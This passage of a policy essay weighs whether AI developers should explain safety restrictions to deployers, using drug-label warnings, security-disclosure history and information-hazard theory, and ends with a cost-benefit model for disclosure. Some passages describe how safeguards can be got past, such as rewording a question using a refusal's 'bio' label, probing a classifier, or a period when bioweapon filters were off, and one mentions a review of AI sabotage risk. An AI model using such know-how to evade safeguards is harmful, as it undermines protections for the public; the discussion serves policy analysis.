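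Most hospitals gave up droperidol at first despite doubts about the warning, perhaps because they could easily switch to other drugs for nausea. The doubts lasted, and in 2015 the American Academy of Emergency Medicine called the evidence for the warning inadequate, according to *Antiemetic prophylaxis with droperidol in morphine-based intravenous patient-controlled analgesia*. The drug still carried the warning when it became widely available again in 2019, after several years of shortages, and hospitals interpreted the warning very differently. Some imposed no restrictions, while others required ECGs even for small doses. The FDA had to clarify that the warning did not cover those doses.

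At Cole's hospital, doctors went back to using droperidol without compulsory monitoring. Inspectors then criticised the hospital for having no system to ensure doctors followed the warning. In response, the hospital added the warning's wording to the screen where doctors order the drug, but monitoring remained "suggested (but not mandatory)". A deployer could similarly comply with a developer's rule by adding a notice to its product that satisfies an audit, without changing anything else.

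The FDA named the danger it was worried about, and its reason does not seem to have been a pretext. Doctors disagreed with its reading of the evidence. Droperidol is therefore a case of level 4 disclosure in which outsiders had to get part of the level 5 information themselves. More openness made the warning less persuasive, which is good if the critics are right. A developer with weak evidence should expect the same if it publishes everything, and should probably reconsider the restriction before it thinks about hiding the evidence.

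### Trust after a concealment

The prescribing figures show little sign that doctors who had learned of one concealed risk distrusted the next warning, though such distrust would be natural. The figures measure trust only indirectly, because doctors may follow advice they do not trust.

After the news about paroxetine, doctors still acted on what the FDA told them about a similar drug. In October 2003 the agency announced that fluoxetine, better known as Prozac, was the only antidepressant it had reviewed that worked in depressed children. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* found that fluoxetine's share of treated cases rose from 13% before the announcement to 28% by the end of the study, although good evidence for the drug had been available earlier. Doctors ignored the FDA's advice to see these patients more often, but they tend to neglect monitoring regardless of the warning.

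Patients and doctors also seem to have made distinctions after Merck withdrew rofecoxib. *Impact of Rofecoxib Withdrawal on Cyclooxygenase-2 Utilization* found that use of related painkillers fell, but a significant proportion of patients stayed on them through the bad publicity. The paper takes this as a sign that people weighed the new information rather than simply panicking.

In the paroxetine case, GSK had concealed the risk but the FDA issued the later warnings, so doctors who stopped trusting GSK could still trust the FDA. Most deployers have no equivalent of the FDA. If the laboratory-assistant company caught its developer giving a false reason for the virology block, the next warning would come from the same developer, so the loss of trust could be greater than any seen in the prescribing data.

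### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug makers and AI developers both hold most of the evidence about their products. To re-analyse Study 329, Le Noury and colleagues needed GSK to release about 77,000 pages of patient records, which they could read only through a website the company chose. A deployer can check for everyday faults more easily than a doctor can. The laboratory-assistant company can ask the model a thousand routine questions in an afternoon and count the errors, while a family doctor can't run a drug trial. But the company depends on the developer, as completely as doctors depended on GSK, to know whether the model would help somebody make a weapon. It can't easily test this itself, because the safeguards block the relevant questions and it may employ nobody who could judge the answers.

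Seeing their patients again did not show doctors that rofecoxib was dangerous. The patients in Moslemzadeh and colleagues' study who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average. These events are common at that age, so a doctor had little reason to blame a painkiller. The study found that researchers could have detected the risk within two years of the drug's launch by using pooled British patient records to compare what patients took just before the event with what they had taken earlier. However, the study's researchers already knew what to look for. An AI developer could similarly search for patterns across many deployers' requests, but it would have no record of outcomes to compare them with.

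Drug labels also need a regulator's approval. GSK's unpublished trials became known largely because in 2002 it asked the FDA to approve paroxetine for children with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and submitted the trials with its application. No agency has to approve an AI developer's usage policy, so developers face no similar requirement to hand over unfavourable results before they can sell. The FDA was an imperfect check, however. It had the heart-attack figures for rofecoxib for 22 months before the label changed, and it approved OxyContin's misleading label.

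The biggest difference between a drug label and an explanation of an AI safety restriction is that an honest label seldom helps anyone do harm. The companies that sold paroxetine and rofecoxib had no good reason to withhold the truth about them, because nobody could have used it to hurt people. An AI developer that fears bioterrorism may have a good reason to withhold details about a restriction, since those details could help an attacker.

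Of these drugs, OxyContin comes closest to that problem, because a full explanation of how the slow release fails would have interested people who wanted to misuse it. But Purdue could have told doctors that OxyContin was as addictive as other oxycodone without explaining how to defeat the slow release. An AI developer can likewise tell deployers about a hazard without giving the details.

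## What has computer security learned from instructions given without reasons?

Security researchers have found that organisations act more often when told exactly what is wrong, but that attackers use the same information. A software company often urges customers to install an update because the version they are running has a flaw. Anyone who learns of the flaw can try to exploit it against customers who have not updated. An AI developer faces the same problem when it restricts a model because of what the model could help someone build.

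Safety restrictions differ from software updates in two ways. A company that installs an update protects itself, whereas the laboratory-assistant company would be watching its customers mainly to protect strangers. A software flaw is also no longer worth hiding once everyone has updated, but a model that can help make a weapon keeps that ability for as long as people can use it, so its developer might have to keep the details secret for years.

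### Password rules and the need to know

In the 1990s many security departments followed the military principle of "need to know". They assumed that the more staff knew about threats and defences, the easier an attack would be, so they handed out password rules with little explanation. In 1999 Adams and Sasse argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* that this secrecy was making organisations less secure.

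Adams and Sasse received 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from a single technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Earlier researchers had found that people chose passwords as short as possible and seldom changed one until shown that it was compromised. Adams and Sasse did not dispute this, but they rejected the usual conclusion that users are careless by nature.

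The interviewees had heard little about real threats and had formed their own theories, many of them wrong. They tended to regard personnel files and email as sensitive, but not customer databases or financial records, which a thief might want more. They were then careful with passwords for the systems they thought important and lax about the rest. Half of those who answered the questionnaire wrote their passwords down.

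This is good evidence of what people do with an unexplained rule, but weaker evidence that an explanation would have changed their behaviour. Adams and Sasse had no comparison group that received the same rules with reasons, and they relied on what people told them. The rules were also a nuisance to follow. Adams, Sasse and Lunt (1997) had earlier found, in *Making Passwords Secure and Usable*, that people's compliance with password rules depended on how secure they thought the system was, how sensitive they thought the information was, and whether the rules fitted their work. An explanation can correct the first two judgements, but it doesn't make a dozen different passwords easier to remember.

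A deployer could form a wrong theory just as easily. If the laboratory-assistant company knows only that it should watch its biology customers, it might look for strangers with no university affiliation. It could overlook a sudden change in the questions coming from a well-known laboratory's account, which could mean that someone has stolen the password.

### Short and detailed notices

Experiments on website owners come close to the comparison missing from medicine. Criminals often plant malicious software on ordinary companies' websites, and volunteers report it to the owners, who can ignore the reports. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, randomly varied whether anyone received a report about an infected site and how much detail the report contained.

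Within a day, 32% of the sites in the detailed-report group were clean, compared with 13% of those in the no-report group. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Short reports had about the same effect as no report.

This evidence comes from owners of real websites and supports the view that a bare instruction achieves little. But the details in the reports may have done more than motivate the owners, since they also helped them find the infection and made the message look less like a scam. A deployer under contract with a developer would not doubt that a refusal message was genuine, so it might respond better to a short notice than a website owner would.

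In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) report a larger experiment that found a smaller benefit. They notified thousands of network operators about security problems, varying the recipient, the length of the message and whether it linked to more information. Notifications worked best when they went directly to the people responsible and gave the details in the message itself. Most recipients still did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and a second message did not help. This is another reason to state the hazard in the refusal itself, although most deployers might still change nothing.

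### Silent patches

Software companies have to decide how much to say whenever they fix a security flaw. In a silent patch, the company includes the fix in an ordinary update without mentioning it. Attackers may not notice the fix, which gives customers time to install the update before anyone exploits the flaw.

The disadvantage is that customers may not hurry to install the update. Updating a company's equipment can mean shutting it down overnight or breaking something that depended on the old version, so administrators put off updates that look routine. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. As early as 2008, Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* that a computer could do much of this work in minutes for some programs. A silent patch may therefore alert skilled attackers to a flaw that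 customers don't know about.

The American security company Fortinet gave its customers this problem in 2025 with FortiWeb, a product that screens traffic to a company's websites. In early October, the security firm Defused publicly reported an attack on FortiWeb. On 28 October, Fortinet released a version that fixed the flaw, but the release notes didn't mention it. Fortinet published a warning on 14 November, rated the flaw critical and confirmed that attackers were using it. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies one week to deal with it.

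For 17 days, customers could have installed the fix but had no particular reason to hurry. If Fortinet stayed quiet to give them time to update before attackers learned of the flaw, it was too late, because some attackers already knew. The security firm VulnCheck criticised silent patching, saying it helps attackers and harms defenders. Fortinet replied that it tries to balance customers' security against transparency. It had a point, because a warning on 28 October would have alerted attackers who had missed the Defused report, and nobody knows how many customers would have updated sooner in response.

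### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Customers are often slow to install a security fix even when they know the reason for it. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Rescorla tracked web servers affected by a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. More than two-thirds were still vulnerable two weeks after the public announcement. Another wave of administrators installed the fix only when someone released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to exploit the flaw. Many seem to have waited for an attack even though they knew one was possible.

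News of real attacks may therefore persuade people more than descriptions of possible ones. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2024 the security-rating company Bitsight reported that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on the list and 621 days to fix other flaws. The list probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since flaws that attract attackers also tend to be more serious, and federal agencies have to meet deadlines for fixing those on the list. Still, listing a flaw tells people that it is urgent without telling them how to exploit it. An AI developer will often have no such news to give, because it imposes a restriction on biology before anyone has used the model to make a weapon.

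Publicity puts pressure on software companies too. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. The companies did not need the flaw explained to them, so they were probably responding to the threat of attacks and embarrassment.

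Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were still secret. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before the public heard of them. After that, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. Disclosure put many more people under attack, but it also gave them the means to protect themselves, which the few earlier victims had lacked.

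How much people disclose also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that the finder immediately published in full with flaws first reported privately. Full publication made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, but did not increase the total number of attacks. A short delay was therefore valuable because it gave customers time to install a fix. Deployers cannot install anything that removes a model's dangerous ability, so an AI developer gains less from a delay unless it uses the time to build better safeguards.

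### The changes to DES

The US government has twice left cryptographers guessing for decades about a choice it would not explain. In the 1970s it adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for protecting unclassified information. IBM had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. DES had a shorter key than IBM's earlier designs, and the rules behind its substitution tables, which help scramble the data, were secret. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read other people's messages. Members of the IBM team later gave conflicting accounts of how much the agency itself had changed the tables.

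Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found DES surprisingly resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers.

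The critics were wrong about the tables but right to worry about the key. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency had pressed for a 48-bit key and compromised on 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Because the NSA had not explained either choice, outsiders could not tell that the tables made the cipher stronger and the key length made it weaker.

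Banks and software companies relied on DES for about two decades despite these suspicions, partly because they had few good alternatives. The secrecy caused more trouble for anyone designing a similar cipher. Biham and Shamir showed that even small changes to the tables could make the cipher much easier to break, and an engineer who did not know the rules could not have predicted this. A deployer that adapts a safeguard to its own product without knowing its purpose could make the same kind of mistake.

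DES is the best historical example of a withheld reason that was dangerous to reveal. But the NSA was protecting more than the public, since Coppersmith wrote that disclosure would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Foreign governments and companies, and presumably some Americans, kept using ciphers that the NSA knew how to attack.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

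The second mystery, which had a much more mundane answer, concerned elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to encrypt messages and sign documents. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that each curve depended on a "seed", an apparently arbitrary number that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Some people feared that the NSA had tried vast numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness that only it knew about.

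They had some grounds for this. The NSA did put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). The best available account of the seeds was not very reassuring either. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, remembered making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could recall the exact words.

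The story turned out to be wrong. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the sentence, and in October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, using Claude, found that there had never been one. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he reproduced the result and calculates that choosing when to start the generator would have given the NSA far too few options to plant the kind of weakness that critics had described. The explanation is slightly incomplete, because the method also produces about as many other valid seeds that were never used, and nobody knows why.

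The missing explanation probably did only modest damage. According to Anthropic, most researchers already trusted the curves, and Valsorda agrees that practitioners had no serious concerns. But he thinks the speculation made people, especially non-specialists, less confident in sound systems. The group that runs Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates, takes a similar view. Robinson (2026) wrote in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt "chips away at trust". Nobody seems to have counted how many engineers avoided the curves because of such doubt.

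The origin of the seeds, unlike the rules behind DES, would not have helped an attacker. The NSA could have prevented 25 years of suspicion by writing down what it did and publishing it. AI developers should find this mistake easy to avoid. A developer that does not record why its filter covers toxicology may be unable to tell deployers in a few years, even if it wants to, and its staff may misremember the reason.

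### The December 2026 warnings

Some of the curves came under a new suspicion less than seven weeks after Anthropic had cleared them of an earlier one. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the algorithms. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly.

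The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers as well. These messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and operators may have to start long before an attack is practical. But a reader could easily take one as a reason to panic and the other as a reason to wait. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive covered the warnings under the headline *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). It reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

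The NSA did give some reasons for hurrying. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications to read later, and that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure in future (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Both warnings would have been true without the new discoveries. The NSA openly said that there was something else, so these reasons were not a pretext, but an operator could not use them to decide which systems to replace first.

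On 5 December the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they were moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out".

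That last detail may have persuaded outsiders more than any reassurance. Changing a large company's encryption is expensive, so they could infer that people who had seen the evidence took it seriously. An AI developer could similarly show that it takes a restriction seriously by applying it to its own staff, as Jeremy Howard proposed in the dispute over Fable.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its findings affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how its researchers had weakened a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher. The company therefore seems to have decided case by case what to publish, although in December it also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

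### How people filled the gap

Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail from the government created an "information vacuum". People online filled it with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some people also confused the first warning with unrelated research on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier.

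Experts drew different conclusions. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA, an older form of encryption. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thought a common group of elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might do as a stopgap. An administrator who followed Valsorda might spend the winter moving systems to RSA, while one who followed Prince would consider that a waste of time.

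Valsorda, who had no inside information, compared the methods the NSA told operators to find and remove with the methods it still allowed, and asked what would explain the difference. Nobody in government has confirmed his answer, but if he is right, the NSA revealed much of its secret by making its advice specific enough for operators to follow. AI developers face the same difficulty, because anyone who sends a classifier enough questions can learn roughly what it blocks and may guess why.

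Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, worries most that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades, which costs more than planning them and can take important systems offline. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, since the companies say the weaknesses have "always existed". There is no public evidence that it did, but many cryptographers distrust the agency, and its silence about DES and the seeds makes the question hard to dismiss. He thinks NIST should speak for the government instead, and that cryptographers should get a briefing and be free to discuss it.

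Britain offered something closer to independent confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he would not name the algorithms, but ruled out an immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse thus told administrators who should worry and how soon, without revealing where an attacker should look.

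### Did organisations hurry?

It is too early to know. Most businesses could ignore the warning, unlike Anthropic when the government ordered it to suspend two models in June. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move on the day of the announcement. Valsorda wrote that he was discussing how to drop the suspect curves wherever he had the authority. But these organisations and people are the most likely to understand a hint. Cloudflare had received a briefing, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries themselves.

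Others saw less need to change their plans. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems have until the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines "aren't optional". Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on 3 December that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, had fallen to a two-year low. But technology shares had been falling for weeks, and investors may have had other reasons to sell.

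The effect of the warning will be hard to measure even later. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without making any decision. Only organisations with old equipment or software of their own have to choose, and the change is most expensive for them.

The discoveries also led Anthropic and OpenAI to announce on 5 December that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A deployer that sells security testing now knows what the companies fear and that the danger is real, but not which algorithms are weak. It can explain to its customers why the model refuses some of their questions, but it can't tell them which of their systems to fix first.

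## When is the reason too dangerous to state, and what can be said instead?

A reason is too dangerous to state when stating it would help attackers more than it would improve deployers' compliance. This is seldom true of a general hazard, such as "this model could help someone make a biological weapon", because the developer has usually published that already. It is more often true of detailed test results and gaps in a safeguard. Even then, the developer has better options than silence, such as briefing vetted customers or asking an outsider to check the evidence, though each has drawbacks.

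### How a true explanation can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts harmful truths into types, three of which apply to explanations of safety restrictions. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public.

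Suppose the developer explains its virology block to the laboratory-assistant company. If the developer hands over transcripts of the model helping with a difficult step in making a weapon, it creates a data hazard. If it says only that the model can do that step, it may still create an idea hazard, because people are more likely to attempt something once they know it is possible. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the nuclear bomb.

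Even a vague explanation can create an attention hazard by showing attackers where to look. An attacker has many possible ways to cause harm and must find one that works. If a developer blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design but explains that it is mainly worried about one of them, the explanation narrows the attacker's search. Bostrom warns that the better defenders get at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

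Stating the reason for a restriction can be especially dangerous when it reveals a weak safeguard. A developer might want deployers to watch for a certain kind of question because its classifier often misses it. Explaining this could help deployers catch those questions, but an attacker who learned of it could immediately use it to get past the classifier.

Public warnings may have given people dangerous ideas before. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite two cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers considered the weapons useful, and developed its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Neither warning explained how to make a weapon. Two cases in a century do not show how often this happens, and it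 is hard to know whether Japan or al-Qaeda would have started anyway.

### When attackers learn more than defenders

Many programmers believe there is "no security through obscurity", while the military has long warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire introduced a model of when each is right. The military saying applies when the enemy would learn a lot from disclosure and one's own side very little. If attackers will find a flaw anyway, and openness brings in people who can fix it, the programmers' saying applies.

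Swire's model rates each factor only as high or low, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. This varies widely between AI safeguards. A classifier gives immediate feedback each time it blocks a question. A system that looks for suspicious patterns across an account gives an attacker almost none until the developer closes the account. Swire thinks secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, so a developer has a better case for hiding which patterns it monitors than for hiding which subjects it blocks.

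The number and skill of the attackers matter too. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly capable, defenders can disclose a danger that is easy to discover, because those attackers probably know about it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an obvious point can be risky to publicise, since most of them might never have thought of it.

Anthropic's Fable 5 system card describes two kinds of attacker that worry the company: people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and well-resourced teams who want to develop a new one. An expert team would probably learn little from a public statement that the model could speed up its work, but revealing which known weapon the model explains best could help a much larger group of people.

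### What happened when biologists withheld results

Biologists have argued about this problem for decades, and Lewis and colleagues review three of their disputes. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that they had made a modified mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Defenders replied that the paper had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and had prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

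In 2011, two laboratories made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread between mammals, and a US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers in full. Withholding the mutations would have made an attack harder, but it would also have kept health officials from knowing which mutations to look for in wild birds.

The third dispute is the most relevant to AI restrictions, because the researchers who withheld information turned out to be wrong about the danger. In 2013, they reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases pending a treatment, so fewer laboratories could work on one or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually got samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

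An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake about its model. If it kept its tests secret, outsiders couldn't discover that it was blocking virology for a bad reason. But a developer can usually explain a restriction with less risk than the biologists faced, because a biologist's paper contains the dangerous knowledge itself, while a developer can describe what its model might help someone do without including any of the model's answers.

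### What the reason adds

An attacker may learn little from the reason if it is already public. The Fable 5 system card states that the underlying model can probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Repeating this in a refusal message would reveal nothing new. The card also lists what expert testers found the model good and bad at, which is more than most deployers need and might be of some use to an attacker.

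Repeating public information can still draw attention to it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes what happened after researchers published their method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. News coverage spelled out the implications for readers who would never have opened the paper. A refusal message carries less of this risk than a newspaper article, since most people who see it have just asked about biology. The argument that the information is already public does not apply when only the developer has the evidence, as is often the case with a new model.

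A restriction also reveals part of its own reason. A company whose virology questions keep getting blocked can guess that the developer is worried about viruses. This is a good argument for explaining a narrow restriction, since the explanation reveals little more, but it is weaker for a broad restriction. If the developer blocks most of biology because of a single technique, the broad block hides the technique, and a precise explanation would expose it. Narrowing the block could expose it too, so the developer has to choose between blocking a lot of harmless work and telling attackers where to look.

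Naming a hazard is also different from describing a method. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. Telling a deployer that a model could help someone make a biological weapon gives away almost none of the puzzle. Naming the step where amateurs usually fail, and which the model makes easy, might give away the hardest piece.

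This distinction fails when a safeguard has a simple gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. If Anthropic had announced the gap while it was open, naming the hazard would also have revealed the method.

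Withholding information also has risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress it often backfire, because an enemy who notices may conclude that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer that suddenly deletes a paragraph about virology from its website could attract more attention than the paragraph did.

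### Safety is not the only motive for secrecy

Even when secrecy would protect the public, a developer may also want it for its own benefit. In the abstract of a later paper, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, Swire writes that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on two "largely independent" questions, whether disclosure helps security and whether it helps the organisation. For example, a description of how a developer trained its biology classifier could help both attackers and competitors.

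The term "information hazard" does not distinguish between these motives. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the risk that a competitor will learn something useful and the risk of embarrassment. A developer that cites an information hazard when it withholds a reason could therefore be telling the truth while protecting only itself.

A developer's motives for withholding a reason can be easier to separate if we imagine two readers, a competitor that would never misuse a model and a terrorist with no interest in the AI business. If the developer minds only the competitor reading its explanation, its motive is commercial, and if it minds only the terrorist, its motive is safety. If it would tell both but not a journalist, it is probably worried about its reputation. A developer with legal grounds might be happy to tell everyone but have to obey an export rule or keep a promise to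 another company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, lists four grounds for removing material from its public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Embarrassment is not one of them, but the list is not exhaustive, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a removed passage fits the ground the company gives.

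In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the removals and public safety for the fifth. METR broadly accepted these reasons, but found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would also have given the reason for the fifth as "public safety and operational security".

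Five passages in one report are weak evidence about developers in general, and the report was not about restrictions on deployers. Still, it was a report about safety, and commercial secrecy accounted for most of what Anthropic removed from it. A deployer given an unexplained restriction therefore has some reason to ask whether the developer is withholding the explanation for safety or for commercial reasons. Bostrom, who takes information hazards very seriously, also points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

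### A simple model

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) advises developers to be open about their safeguards "while protecting integrity", but does not say how to balance the two. A rough calculation makes the choice clearer. A developer should disclose a reason if

**N × (c₁ − c₀) × h > Δp × H**

The left side is the benefit of better compliance. N is the number of deployers, c₀ is the share that comply when not given the reason, c₁ is the share that comply when given it, and h is the expected harm from one deployer that does not comply. The right side is the expected harm from helping attackers. Δp is how much disclosure raises the chance of a serious misuse, and H is the harm that misuse would cause.

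Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers, and fully explaining a restriction would raise compliance from 70% to 80%. If each noncompliant deployer causes an expected $50,000 of harm, the 100 extra deployers that comply would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If a serious misuse would cause $1 billion of harm, the developer should explain the restriction fully unless that would raise the chance of such misuse by more than 0.5 percentage points.

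The developer could also name the hazard but leave out the evidence. Suppose this raises compliance only to 78%, but adds just 0.02 percentage points to the chance of misuse, while the full explanation adds 0.2. The table compares both options with giving no reason. Its last two rows show what happens if reasons have only a tenth as much effect on compliance.

| | Compliance | Harm prevented | Cost of added misuse | Net gain |
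|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | 78% | $4 million | $0.2 million | $3.8 million |
| Full explanation | 80% | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Hazard only, weak effect | 70.8% | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Full explanation, weak effect | 71% | $0.5 million | $2 million | −$1.5 million |

In the first pair, both options are better than silence, but naming the hazard is better than giving the full explanation. Adding the evidence would prevent another $1 million of harm but create another $1.8 million of risk. If reasons barely affect compliance, the full explanation does more harm than good, and naming the hazard is only just worthwhile. If reasons have no effect, then by this calculation the developer should say nothing.

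The effect could realistically be weak. In the experiment on social distancing, messages changed people's feelings slightly but not their plans. Nobody has measured either Δp or how much a reason changes a deployer's behaviour. A developer may find Δp even harder to estimate, because it would have to guess what unknown attackers already know.

A pandemic could cost far more than $1 billion, but raising H would probably raise h too, leaving the case for secrecy about as strong as before. A deployer that ignores a biology restriction is dangerous mainly because it might let the same catastrophe happen. In the original example, an h of $50,000 could represent a one-in-20,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same chance makes h $50 million, and the break-even point stays at 0.5 percentage points. If H rose to $1 trillion and h stayed at $50,000, the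 developer should stay silent unless disclosure raised the chance of misuse by less than one in 200,000.

To justify secrecy, a developer has to argue that explaining the restriction would make a catastrophe more likely, even after allowing for the deployers that would take more care if they knew the reason. The severity of the catastrophe is not enough on its own.

The model leaves out several possible effects. Some deployers might overreact to a frightening reason and drop useful work, as doctors did with varenicline. Others might conclude that the rule is meant for somebody else, which would make c₁ lower than c₀. If a developer is caught hiding a reason, deployers may take its later warnings less seriously. If secrecy attracts attackers, as Bostrom suggests it can, Δp could be negative.

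### Categories of reason

The simplest alternative to a full explanation is a label, such as the "bio" on Anthropic's refusals. Even a label can help attackers. Someone who asks a long question about both viruses and computer code can learn from "bio" which part to reword, which they couldn't learn from a message saying only that the request failed. The developer can reduce this risk by sending the label to the deployer and letting the deployer decide what to show the end user, which is roughly how Anthropic's API already works.

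The bigger weakness is that a label explains so little. Developers could add one sentence about the hazard from the system card. This would take almost no effort and give attackers no information they could not already read.

### Fuller briefings for vetted deployers

A developer could give the detailed reason only to organisations it has checked. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who gets access to hazardous information as one way to help good actors more than bad ones. Developers already vet customers who want fewer safeguards, which is much of the work needed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced a programme to give approved users access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5, the version without Fable's biology block. Anthropic presented the programme as a way to use the model, but a developer could also explain the danger to the same customers.

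Briefing only vetted companies would leave out many of the people who most need an explanation. Approved laboratories are no longer blocked, but the laboratory-assistant company still runs into the restriction every day and may be too small to pass the vetting or to spare anyone to apply. Large companies, which already have lawyers and contacts at the developer, would learn even more than their smaller rivals. They could then design better products around the restriction, which would give them a commercial advantage. For the same reason, a developer might be reluctant to brief a competitor.

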